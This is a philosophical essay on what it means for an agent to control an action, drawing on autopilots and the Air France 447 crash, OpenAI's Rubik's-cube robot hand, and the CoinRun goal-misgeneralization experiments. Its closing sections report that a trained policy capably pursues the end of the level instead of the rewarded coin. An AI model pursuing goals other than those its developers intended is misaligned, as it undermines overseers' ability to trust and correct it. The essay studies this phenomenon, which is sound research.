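*Agentially Controlled Action* classes Frankfurt's account with several others as "mere capacity views", which hold that an agent controls a movement if she could intervene in it. Helen Steward emphasises a person's continuing power to prevent, stop or alter the movement, even if she isn't supervising the details. Levy requires that she be able both to stop and to continue the movement intentionally. For an action to be intentional, Di Nucci also requires that one can reasonably expect the agent to know what she is doing. Someone who returns a call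 from an unknown number and happens to reach a friend has not intentionally called that friend. A pilot who knows that the autopilot is holding 35,000 feet, and can disconnect it, meets all these conditions.

But only the driver can correct the coasting car if it drifts, whereas the autopilot already corrects the aircraft. The monitoring pilot is therefore more like someone breathing without attending to it, which is the paper's main counterexample. People can take over their breathing, but that ability does not make each breath something they do.

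Defenders of capacity views have tried to avoid counting unattended breathing as something we do. Di Nucci and Levy both point out that we have only limited control over such processes, since nobody can stop breathing or blinking for good. The paper's counterexamples are swallowing and posture. Some people with a fear of swallowing avoid it for long periods, and a determined person could perhaps manage her posture deliberately all day. Yet routine swallowing isn't something a person does in the way that she drinks a glass of water.

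Another defence would require the agent to be aware that she can intervene. If she must be thinking of this as she acts, the condition excludes ordinary actions, because an experienced driver changes gear without thinking about how she would correct a slip. If the awareness only has to be available when needed, unattended breathing again counts as action. Defenders could also accept that all breathing is action, but then people would be acting even when sound asleep.

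The paper itself requires actual intervention, so it has to explain why the downhill driver is acting when she seems to do nothing. It answers that she is attending to the car's speed and direction and continually deciding to leave them alone. If she closed her eyes, or became absorbed in remembering an argument at work, she would no longer be in control.

This is a plausible description of good driving, and it distinguishes a pilot who scans her instruments from one who is daydreaming. But the driver's attention changes only the driver, not the car's path, since the car would have rolled the same way if she had looked elsewhere. So the paper's solution weakens its own requirement that the agent intervene in the movement. The resulting view is close to Frankfurt's, with the added condition that the agent be paying attention. Asma (2021), in *The Guidance Theory of Action*, also finds the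 existing capacity accounts problematic but wants to draw on a different claim of Frankfurt's, that actions and mere movements are inherently different.

The breathing example shows that being ready to intervene isn't enough to make another mechanism's corrections one's own. But the pilot chose 35,000 feet and engaged the autopilot, whereas nobody chooses the level of oxygen in their blood. She therefore keeps the aircraft at that altitude by means of the autopilot, although the individual movements of the elevators are not her actions.

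### What makes a correction the agent's own

A causal theorist might say that the pilot guides even the elevator movements, because they carry out her intention. On one common version of the causal theory, an intention guides behaviour through a feedback mechanism that compares what is happening with what the agent intended. An autopilot does nearly the same thing when it compares the aircraft's altitude with the one the pilot entered.

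Buehler's *Agential capacities* (2022) argues that such theories leave out what matters. Thermostats and the hormone system also contain feedback mechanisms, and it is doubtful that such a mechanism would amount to a person's guidance just because it helped carry out her intention. In an earlier paper, Buehler distinguishes states that constitute guidance from those that are only a causal background to it. A commitment to eating fruit makes someone more likely to pick up an apple, but doesn't steer her hand to it. The pilot's decision to fly at 35,000 feet could likewise be only a causal background to the movement of the elevators.

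Buehler's own answer is that people's capacity to guide their attention, and perhaps everything else they guide, consists in the workings of the executive system. This is the system that, on his account, controls the macaque's search for berries. It has four functions, which Buehler illustrates with a birdwatcher looking for a robin:

- switching sets up the task, by activating an image of a robin and the abilities needed to search for one;
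- maintenance keeps the image active in working memory;
- resource allocation strengthens the processes that help the search;
- inhibition suppresses distractions, such as a bright yellow flower.

Much of the evidence comes from laboratory searches. In one task, people look for a green diamond among green circles and a single red diamond. The red diamond slows them down, and their eye movements often bend towards it before turning away. When experimenters ask people to hold other things in working memory, distractors draw their attention more strongly and the search takes longer. Beginning a search, in turn, produces brain activity associated with storing the target and suppressing distractors. Damage to the early visual areas would disrupt a search as well, but Buehler replies that it would also disrupt many shifts of attention that people don't guide.

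This explains how people guide their attention, but not yet why the guidance belongs to the whole person, when the executive system is only a part of her. Buehler's two reasons are that the system takes account of her beliefs, desires and intentions, and that it coordinates activity across most of her other systems. The brainstem's regulation of breathing does much less of either. *On action and integration* also uses the executive system's functional role to specify the kind of integration characteristic of human action.

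Some parts of an autopilot resemble the executive functions. It switches from climbing to holding as the aircraft nears its target altitude, it stores that target, and it filters noise from the sensors. It has no obvious counterpart to resource allocation. The larger difference is that an autopilot in altitude-hold mode has no other goals or beliefs for its corrections to take into account, so it will hold 35,000 feet even if that takes the aircraft into a thunderstorm. It also regulates only a few of the aircraft's systems, while other equipment or people manage the fuel, the radio and the cabin.

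These differences make an autopilot a poor candidate for guidance, but they don't prove that it cannot guide, because Buehler doesn't claim that an executive system is necessary for guidance in every possible creature. In an airliner, the people in the cockpit perform most of the functions that resemble executive control.

### Air France flight 447

The crew of Air France flight 447 were doing this kind of work shortly before they lost control of their aircraft. The following account comes mainly from *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the official investigation by the BEA, the French air safety authority.

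The Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at about 35,000 feet, with the autopilot and automatic thrust system engaged. The crew wanted to climb out of the cloud, but the air was too warm. At 2:06 UTC, the pilot flying warned the cabin crew to expect turbulence. About two minutes later, the crew put the autopilot in heading mode and turned about 12 degrees to the left, probably to avoid weather they had seen on the radar. They also decided to slow down, and turned on the engine de-icing. The crew were combining information from several sources and adjusting several systems, while the autopilot only had to fly the new heading.

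At 2:10:05 the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed. The speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The Flight Safety Foundation explains that the electronic flight control system reacted as designed by rejecting the unreliable data, disengaging the autopilot and reverting to a mode that gave the pilots less protection against leaving the safe range of flight. The autopilot stopped controlling the aircraft because the system no longer had consistent measurements of airspeed, not because a gust had overpowered it.

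The captain was resting, and the two copilots now had to fly by hand, recognise that the speed readings were false and apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed. The pilot flying took the controls at once, but within about ten seconds he had raised the nose to 11 degrees. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and then stalled, meaning that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds while he kept raising the nose. The crew never diagnosed the stall. At 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 228 people on board.

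Whether the flight had been under the crew's guidance until 2:10:05 depends on how one reads Frankfurt's second condition. The crew were certainly prepared to intervene. They were in a position to deal effectively with bad weather, as they had just shown by turning to avoid it, but turned out not to be in a position to deal with blocked probes. AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* says that neither copilot had training in flying the jet by hand at high altitude, although BEA records that the one in the left seat had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed. A crew can therefore guide a flight with respect to some disturbances and not others, so "ready to intervene" is incomplete until one specifies the disturbance.

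The accident is also a problem for the view that control consists in actually intervening. For hours the copilots had hardly needed to touch the controls, and the aircraft had stayed where they wanted it. After the autopilot disconnected they intervened constantly, yet BEA states that they did not control the flight path. A defender of the view can reply that the pilot flying controlled the movements of his own hand, and that pulling back the stick was plainly his action. That seems right, but then controlling one's interventions is different from controlling what they are supposed to correct.

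By the end it was not even clear which copilot's guidance the aircraft might have been under. At 2:11:37 the copilot in the left seat said "controls to the left" and took priority over the other sidestick, without announcing that he had taken priority. The pilot flying took priority back almost immediately, also without announcing it. About two minutes later, the recorder registered both copilots moving their sidesticks at the same time.

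### Control and selection

When the captain returned to the cockpit, at around 2:11:42, the aircraft was falling through about 35,000 feet at roughly 10,000 feet per minute. Its altitude briefly matched the one the crew had held earlier, but nobody would say they were controlling the altitude at that moment. This is why Shepherd measures control by success across many circumstances rather than by a single match.

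Suppose an autopilot keeps an aircraft within 100 feet of its target in 998 of 1,000 stretches of ordinary turbulence, a success rate of 0.998. Suppose it also disconnects in each of 1,000 cases of blocked airspeed probes, a success rate of 0. The average, 0.499, does not accurately describe its performance in either situation. The crew's success rate with blocked probes would be a separate figure, which we cannot determine from one accident.

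These rates count as a degree of control in Shepherd's sense only if there is also a plan-state behind them. The altitude setting, like a thermostat's set-point, is a weak candidate because it specifies a result without a way to reach it. The route in an airliner's flight management computer is a better one because it is an ordered list of points, which for flight 447 included INTOL, SALPU, ORARO and TASIL. In Brand's terms, flying to each point is a type of behaviour, the list puts these behaviours in order, and the destination can serve as the goal. When the autopilot is following the route, deleting a point changes where the aircraft goes, so the list helps to cause the behaviour it describes.

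But a plan-state must also belong to an agent, and it is doubtful that the autopilot is one. The pilots meet this condition much more clearly, since they intend to fly the route and normally do so by using the autopilot. On Shepherd's account they can therefore exercise control over the aircraft's course without making the corrections themselves.

Wu's criterion of selection for action also suggests that the crew guided the flight. An autopilot has more inputs and outputs than a thermostat, but once the crew have chosen a mode, fixed rules link each error to a response. At 2:08 the crew had radar returns, a temperature reading and a layer of cloud to respond to, and they could have turned either way, slowed down or continued as they were. They chose to turn left, and the autopilot carried out the turn.

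## A robot hand with fixed weights, and whether control belongs to the policy or its training

It isn't obvious whether a robot's policy or the optimizer that trained it controls what the robot does. The two usually run at different times, whereas an airliner's pilot and autopilot are both present during the flight. If a robot drops fewer objects than it did a year ago, an optimizer may well have changed its policy. But when the robot stops a particular object from slipping out of its grasp, the optimizer may have been off for months.

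OpenAI's 2019 robot hand is a good test case because its makers interfered with it in several ways and even wiped its memory. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes how the hand was trained and how it responded to these disturbances. The hand's success rates date from 2019 and don't show how well robots handle objects in 2026.

### Training in varied simulations

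The hand has five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. Ordinary software, not the policy, computes the moves that solve the puzzle and passes them to the policy one at a time as subgoals. A subgoal is either a rotation, which turns the top face of the cube by 90 degrees, or a flip, which brings a different face to the top. The policy has to find finger movements that achieve each subgoal without dropping the cube.

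About 12 times a second, the policy receives estimates of where the fingertips and the cube are, along with the current subgoal and how far the cube is from it. It then outputs a small change in the position of each joint. The hand is therefore teleological in the cybernetic sense, as the thermostat is.

The reward also depended on that distance. At each training step, the optimizer received a reward for any reduction in the distance, plus 5 points if the cube reached a subgoal and a 20-point penalty if the hand dropped the cube. The policy never received the reward as an input.

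OpenAI trained the policy entirely in simulation, where it gained the equivalent of about 13,000 years of experience. Friction and elasticity are hard to model in an object as complicated as a Rubik's cube, so a policy that works on one simulated cube may fail on a real one. The team therefore varied the simulation. Training began in a single simulated world based on measurements of the real robot. A program then widened the range of conditions when the policy did well at the edge of that range and narrowed it when the policy did badly there. By the end, the simulated cubes were 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and weighed 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength.

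The policy's network also had a memory in the form of an LSTM, a layer that carries a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. These numbers keep changing after training ends, even though the weights stay fixed. The team reasoned that no single way of moving the fingers would suit every simulated world, so training should favour a policy that detects how the current cube behaves and adjusts to it. They called this "emergent meta-learning", meaning that the network comes to learn during use although nobody programmed it to.

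### How often the hand succeeded

To test the real hand, the team gave it a solved cube and had it perform a fixed sequence of moves that would scramble the cube. This is about as hard as solving the cube from that scrambled state. The sequence had 43 subgoals (26 rotations and 17 flips). A trial ended early if the hand dropped the cube or took more than 128 seconds on one subgoal.

In ten trials using a cube with sensors that reported the angles of its faces, the best policy completed the whole sequence twice and at least half of it six times. When cameras supplied the angles instead, the same policy completed half the sequence twice and never completed the whole sequence. A policy trained on a hand-chosen range of conditions completed only 1.8 subgoals on average, even with the sensors.

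OpenAI's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), says that the robot solves the cube 60% of the time. That figure comes from trials with sensors in the cube, on scrambles that take 15 rotations to undo. For the hardest scrambles, the figure is 20%.

If we score the hand as Shepherd scores a darts player, its success rate for the whole sequence is 0.2 with the sensors and 0 without them. The weights were the same in both cases, so the score describes the policy together with its sources of information. With only ten trials of one sequence, one more success would have raised 0.2 to 0.3.

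These rates are degrees of control only if the system contains a plan-state, and the subgoal is as weak a candidate for one as a thermostat's setting. The announcement also reports that the team could tell from the policy's memory alone whether the hand was about to spin the cube or turn its top face. The memory therefore carries information about the coming movement, but this doesn't show that it represents the movement or helps to cause it.

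### Interfering with the hand

Akkaya and colleagues put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. None of this was part of the policy's training. They report that the policy still completed multiple rotations and flips under every condition. OpenAI makes the stronger claim that the robot could perform most flips and rotations, but the team didn't count the failures, so we can't calculate a success rate for any condition.

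The hand's ordinary mistakes are just as relevant to Frankfurt's account. It sometimes turned the wrong face, and the best policies then usually turned that face back and resumed the original subgoal. When the whole cube slipped round instead of a single face turning, the policy usually changed its grip and tried again. A lack of friction may explain the slip, but it doesn't explain why the policy changed its grip, so the behaviour is purposive in Frankfurt's sense.

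The most informative experiments took place in simulation, where the team could run 10,000 trials of 50 flips each. The first flip took longest. After several more, the average settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds faster than the first. The team then interfered after the 10th flip and again after the 30th, in one of three ways:

- **Wiping the memory.** The next flip took longer, and then the times came down again. The delay was smaller than at the start of a trial, probably because the cube was already well placed in the hand. The hand hardly ever failed as a result.
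- **Changing the physics.** The program chose new values for the cube's size, the friction and so on, but left the memory alone. Flips again became slower and then faster, but this time the hand failed more often than after a wipe. Akkaya and colleagues suggest that the policy made movements that would have suited the old conditions.
- **Disabling a joint.** Failures rose sharply and then became less common. But the hand never did quite as well as one that had lost a joint at the start of the trial, and neither did as well as an intact hand.

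The team averaged times only over trials that reached all 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the hardest simulated worlds would have dropped out of the average as the hand failed, and the average would have improved even if the policy had not adapted.

They also trained a small separate network to predict facts about the simulated world from the policy's memory. At the start of a trial, its predictions were little better than chance. Later it classified the cube as larger or smaller than average with more than 80% accuracy, but it did much worse on the cube's weight, at 50–60%. The policy's memory therefore contains information about the cube's size, and the memory wipe shows that the policy uses something in its memory. Together, these results make a good case that the policy gathers information about the cube and acts on it, but they don't prove that size is part of what it uses.

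### The case for the optimizer

A well-known definition of agency supports crediting the optimizer with control, even though the policy can do all this while the optimizer is off. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes, roughly, that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise its profit counts as an agent because it would set a different price if its customers cared more about cost. A rock that happens to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

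The definition excludes a thermostat because it doesn't adapt when someone connects it to an air conditioner. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. In reinforcement learning, they likewise count the training process as an agent, but generally not the policy it produces, because a frozen policy won't adapt.

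Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse heads left or right. There is ice on the floor, so it ends up on the side it headed for with probability p = 0.75 and slips to the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The mouse can therefore get the cheese in two ways if it heads right. It can land on the right when the cheese is there, or slip to the left when the cheese is there instead:

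P(cheese if it heads right) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70

Heading left succeeds with probability 0.30, so the mouse should head right. Now suppose someone moves the cheese, so that q = 0.1. Heading right then succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that knows about the change will head left. If instead the ice changes so that p = 0.25, the mouse should also head left, because it will probably slip to the right, where the cheese is.

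Kenton and colleagues use such changes to work out the mouse's goal. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop responding to changes in the ice. It would respond to changes in the cheese's location as long as its choice of direction still affected whether it got the cheese. So the mouse values its position only as a means to the cheese.

We can replace the mouse with a simple policy and an optimizer that receives a reward of 1 for each piece of cheese. With the original ice and cheese, the optimizer settles on a policy of heading right. If someone moves the cheese during training, heading right brings less reward, so the optimizer changes the policy to heading left. If someone moves the cheese after training ends, the policy keeps heading right and gets the cheese 30% of the time, however many rounds it plays. The optimizer and the policy together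 satisfy the definition, but the frozen policy alone doesn't.

The hand's policy, however, has a memory. Suppose the frozen mouse policy also remembers whether it slipped in each of the last ten rounds and, if it slipped in most of them, heads left so that it slides right. The table gives each system's chance of getting the cheese once it has had time to adjust.

| What changes | Still in training | Frozen, no memory | Frozen, remembers slips |
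|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| The ice (p = 0.25) | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| The cheese (q = 0.1) | 70% | 30% | 30% |

The hand resembles the policy in the last column. Its weights stay fixed, but it adapts, at least partly, when a joint stops working or the physics changes. It can't adapt to a change in what earns reward, because it receives no reward. If OpenAI had decided after training that the hand should throw the cube across the room, the optimizer could have produced a policy that did so, but the existing policy would have kept holding the cube.

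The case for the optimizer is therefore strong as an explanation of what the policy is for, but weaker as an explanation of how the hand copes with a difficult cube. Kenton and colleagues say only that policies "in general" are not agents, which leaves room for exceptions. Three of them also helped write a later post, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, that treats agency more as a matter of degree. It lists reinforcement-learning policies among its examples of agents and proposes measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts to different changes. By those measures, the hand adapts to new physics within a few flips but never fully makes up for a missing joint.

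### Two kinds of cause

The philosopher Fred Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes, from *Explaining Behavior* (1988), helps to separate the two claims to control. A triggering cause makes a process happen at a particular time. A structuring cause explains why the system is set up so that the trigger has that effect. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press triggers the ring. The electrician who connected the button to the bell is part of the structuring cause, because the wiring explains why pressing the button rings the bell rather than turning on the porch light.

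When the cube slips, the policy uses the sensor readings to change the hand's grip. The reward and the training explain why it tightens the fingers instead of opening the hand. "The policy" can therefore be a good answer to the question of why the fingers tightened just then, and "the optimizer" to the question of why the policy responds to slips that way.

This weakens the case for attributing control to the optimizer, though it doesn't yet settle whether the optimizer or the policy has control. Structuring a system's responses is different from controlling what it does at a given moment, and the optimizer only structured the deployed hand's responses. Similarly, the electrician isn't ringing the bell when the visitor presses the button, even though the bell wouldn't ring without her work, and a father who taught his daughter to catch isn't catching the ball when she plays years later.

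The hand's memory complicates this division. In the first few flips of a trial, the policy collects information that changes how it will respond to later slips, so its own recent experience becomes part of the structuring cause. The experiment with changed physics suggests this, because the hand failed more often when its memory came from before the change.

Dretske also thought that a history of learning helps to make behaviour an action. As Butlin (2022) explains the theory in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, action is behaviour governed by thought, and thoughts acquire this role through learning. For example, a bird's visual system enters a certain state when a red pellet is in view. Pecking in that state is rewarding, so the bird learns to peck whenever it is in that state. It acquires this habit partly because the state is correlated with red pellets, and so, for Dretske, the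 state comes to represent them. On this view, the hand's training doesn't compete with the policy for control, and may be what makes the policy's outputs actions.

### Why Butlin counts a trained policy as an agent

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories, meets them. Patterns of activity inside it become correlated with pandas, and it learns to output "panda" because of that correlation. Yet it only labels the picture it is given and doesn't seem to pursue any goal.

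AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the system receives the correct answer after each attempt. Its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a score, and its outputs affect its later inputs. It may therefore have to produce outputs that bring no immediate reward but make a later one possible. Butlin describes a learning process that takes this into account as sensitive to instrumental value. On his account, an agent is a system that produces some outputs selectively because of such a process.

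He illustrates the process with Q-learning, a method that stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step, it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward just received, γ is a number that discounts later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new state. For example, suppose a hand must loosen its grip, which earns 0, before it can turn a face, which earns 5. If γ is 0.9, all the estimates start at 0, and each update corrects the whole error, then the estimate for turning rises to 5 after the first successful turn. The next time the hand loosens its grip, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the estimate for loosening rises to 4.5, although loosening itself has never earned anything. OpenAI used a different algorithm for its hand, but also trained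 a network to estimate future reward.

Butlin counts such a system as an agent even after engineers freeze it and it can no longer learn, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. On his view, a system becomes an agent gradually during training.

Butlin holds that a frozen policy is generally an agent, which Kenton and colleagues deny. They also disagree about systems like the mouse during training. The mouse starts every round from the same square, so its choice never affects the situation it faces next. Such problems are called multi-armed bandits. Butlin says that systems that solve them are generally not agents, because they don't need to use the effects of their outputs on later inputs. Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm and find a decision in it. So the disagreement is partly about what sort of adaptation matters. For Kenton and colleagues,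 it is enough that the system would choose differently if its choices had different effects. Butlin also requires the system to learn how one choice makes another available.

The training of OpenAI's robot hand poses a hard case for Butlin. The team changed the network's design several times over months of training. To avoid starting again, they trained each new network to copy the old one's outputs, which brought its performance very close to the old one's, and then resumed reinforcement learning. Butlin says that a system trained by supervised learning to mimic a reinforcement-learning agent isn't an agent. Unlike in ordinary supervised learning, the new network's outputs determined what inputs it received next, but it was still trained on what the old network would have done, not on which actions would lead to reward. By Butlin's standard, then, the new network was probably not an agent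 when the copying ended and became one as reinforcement learning resumed, even though its handling of the cube may hardly have changed.

Butlin accepts consequences of this kind. He says that a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, wouldn't be an agent at first. He cares about history because he wants it to explain how a system can have goals and fail to meet them. But history is a poor guide to what is controlling the fingers now. The copied network would detect the same slips as the original and correct nearly all of them in the same way. The robot hand therefore supports Frankfurt's view that an action doesn't need any particular causal history.

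Butlin objects that theories based only on immediate causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a program that has learned to play Atari games, because neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. But the hand moves the cube, receives new information about where the cube has gone, and moves it again, whereas AlexNet only labels a picture. One could use this difference to distinguish the hand from an image classifier without considering how either was trained, though it doesn't show that the hand is an agent.

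### Whether it depends on where we draw the boundary

A different response is that the dispute has no single answer. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame. A frame includes a boundary between the system and its surroundings, and criteria for deciding whether the system is the source of its actions, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adaptation.

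They take their example of a boundary from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person can use a stick to feel the way or to push things, and for some purposes it makes sense to treat the stick as part of the person. We could likewise draw a boundary around the hand's weights, around the weights and the memory, or around the policy with its cameras and the software that chooses the moves. We could also include the optimizer. Kenton and colleagues would find an agent inside the boundary that includes the optimizer, but might not find one inside the others.

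Kenton and colleagues accept that their method's results depend on which variables the model includes. In their example, someone designs a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and whether the reading is correct, the method identifies the blueprint as a decision. If the model leaves out the blueprint, the method identifies the thermometer as the decision instead. This makes some sense, because somebody did decide to make that thermometer, but it means that the method can label something a decision without showing that the thing made one.

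Abel and colleagues also discuss fixed policies, which always give the same output for the same input. Such a policy is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but not if the rule itself has to change. A defender of the optimizer could use this distinction to explain away the experiments with the hand. The policy is a function from everything it has received so far to its next movement, and when the joint stopped working, the inputs changed but the function stayed the same.

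The robot hand adapts even though its policy is a fixed function from its past inputs to its next action. We could also describe a woman as a function from everything that has ever happened to her to what she does next. On that description, she wouldn't have adapted even if she had moved to France and learned French. A notion of adaptation that applies to people has to count changes in memory, and the hand's memory changes too.

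Where we draw the policy's boundary makes less difference to other facts about the hand. Wiping the memory makes the next flip take longer, whether we draw the boundary around the weights alone, so that the wipe changes the policy's surroundings, or include the memory, so that the wipe is more like an injury. The choice also doesn't change what the hand needs to recover from a slip. The hand keeps recovering with the optimizer switched off, but it would stop recovering if someone disconnected the policy from the motors.

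Abel and colleagues call the commitments that make up a frame arbitrary. They also acknowledge that it is unclear how to choose a frame and that they haven't formally proved that agency depends on one. Their argument shows that one has to choose a frame, but not that every choice is equally good. Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but the road is still the right frame for enforcing a speed limit. A frame that includes the optimizer is a bad one for explaining what kept the cube from falling on a particular afternoon in OpenAI's laboratory, because the optimizer wasn't running then.

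## The CoinRun agent, and which goal its behaviour has

OpenAI's robot hand received each subgoal as an input, so an observer could look up which face of the cube it was supposed to turn. A policy that plays a video game usually receives only the picture on the screen, so an observer has to infer its goal from how it plays. An experiment with a game called CoinRun shows that an observer can watch a policy play well for a long time and still not know what its goal is.

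### The coin that moved

In CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Software generates the levels because the game's makers wanted to test how well policies perform on new levels.

Since at least 2016, people worried about AI safety had discussed whether a trained system might keep its skills in a new setting but use them to pursue the wrong goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave what they describe as the first experimental demonstrations. They trained a policy for 200 million time steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. Touching the coin earned 10 points, the only reward, and ended the level. Unlike the robot hand's policy, this one had no memory and chose each move from the current image alone.

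The team then put the coin in random places that the player could reach, and ran the policy without further training. The policy still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. They call it goal misgeneralization when a policy earns little reward in a new setting because it appears to pursue something other than what its training rewarded, even though it still acts capably. A policy that ran into the first enemy because it had lost its skill would also earn little reward, but that would not be goal misgeneralization.

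A policy that ignores coins will still run into many of them, so Langosco and colleagues estimated how often a policy would collect the coin if it were invisible. Their policy skipped the coin less often than this estimate implied, so the coin may have had some influence on it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. The policy got the coin in 59.13% of them, and a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. The original team used a different baseline, so the two teams' scores aren't directly comparable. Armstrong and colleagues think the policy's lead of 3.63 percentage points may come only from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also show a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall for ever while the coin is visible behind the agent.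 This is better evidence than the percentages that the policy wasn't seeking the coin.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the resulting policy was much better at finding coins that had moved. In another replication, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that scattering the training coins across the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for their policy to cope with coins anywhere. Mazes required more variation in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to find cheese that was always near the upper right corner, and it kept heading for that corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large region.

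### Scheffler's cat

Someone who watched the original policy only during training could guess that its goal was to get the coin, or that it was to reach the end of the level. Let R be a reward of 1 for first touching the coin, and R′ a reward of 1 for first reaching the right-hand end. In each of the 100,000 training levels, the player earns both rewards at once, so whatever maximises R also maximises R′, and no level favours either guess.

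The same behaviour fits several goals, and feedback doesn't determine which one it has. This is the goal-indeterminacy objection to feedback accounts of purpose. The philosopher Israel Scheffler, who wrote about such accounts in "Thoughts on Teleology" (1959), called it the "difficulty of multiple goals" in a 1963 book. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) recounts the book's example, in which a cat crouches in front of a mousehole but nothing comes out. We would say it is trying to catch a mouse, but its crouching is equally consistent with trying to catch a bird.

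Scheffler was discussing goals that a system never reaches. The CoinRun policy shows that the difficulty also arises with goals a system does reach, because in training the policy reliably reached both the coin and the end of the level.

A natural answer is that the cat would have chased a mouse if one had appeared. Scheffler replied that it would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had been within its range, yet it wasn't crouching at the hole to get cream. If everything the cat would have pursued counted as its goal, it would have far too many goals.

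### Separating a goal from a way of pursuing it

A mathematical result makes the problem worse. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an observer can work out what a person wants from what the person does. They describe the person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with it if

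p(R) = π

In the CoinRun case, suppose that the player is in the middle of a level, with the coin to its left and the end to its right. It can go left or right, and it goes right. Three of the pairs that fit this choice are:

| Reward for left (coin) | Reward for right (end) | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Takes the action with the higher reward | Right |
| 0 | −1 | Takes the action with the lower reward | Right |
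| 0 | 0 | Goes right whatever the rewards are | Right |

Adding 1 to both rewards in the second row gives 1 for the coin and 0 for the end, which ranks the actions in the same order. So the second row describes a system that prefers the coin but does the opposite.

A less peculiar rival explanation is that the system's goal is the coin, but its planner always searches for it at the right-hand end. Such a system would go right both in training, when the coin is there, and after the coin has moved. An observer could therefore attribute the failure to a bad search method instead of a different goal.

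The general theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and outputs the policy. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation.

Scientists often choose between rival explanations by preferring the simplest, but the paper's main result is that this fails too. The paper measures a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any compatible pair is enough to reconstruct the policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Each pair in the table takes only a few more instructions than the policy, so it is about as simple as a compatible pair can be. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few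 instructions, so a sensible interpretation always has an opposite that is nearly as simple. These claims assume a "reasonable" programming language, a term with no settled definition.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to make assumptions that can't come from observation. The obvious one for CoinRun is that the policy is reasonably good at pursuing whatever goal it has, which excludes a system that always does the opposite of what it prefers. Training doesn't establish this assumption, because it rewards only behaviour and would have rewarded either system for behaving the same way. But we make the same assumption about other people, and it would be odd not to make it about a policy that jumps so skilfully. The assumption still allows for a coin-seeker that looks in the wrong place, since a competent person can look for her keys where she always leaves them when they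 are somewhere else. However, she would pick them up if she saw them on the table, whereas the policy kept jumping at the wall with the coin on its screen.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to build an agent that would find the coin anyway. Their program compared the training levels with 50 new ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could then choose between them by looking at two pictures. An agent trained further on the chosen reward got the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, and one that gave both candidates equal weight got it in 65.42%. The method belongs to Armstrong's company, which also produced these figures. Even if the figures are right, the person's choice shows only which goal the makers want the agent to have, and the original policy might still have been aiming at something else.

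In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau similarly argues that someone caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl doesn't give the marble a goal.

### Changing the circumstances

Moving the coin separates the two guesses that training could not. Langosco and colleagues also considered a third, that the policy was heading for a tall wall. To test it they made the end wall permeable, so that the player could walk through. If we assume a competent policy, the candidates predict different things:

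| Level | Get the coin | Go to the end wall | Keep moving right | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Reaches the coin at the wall | Reaches the coin at the wall | Reaches the coin at the wall | As all three predict |
| Coin moved | Goes to the coin | Goes to the wall | Goes right until the wall stops it | Generally went on to the wall |
| Permeable wall | Goes to the coin | Stays at the wall or returns to it | Goes through the wall | Went through in all 114 cases that reached it |

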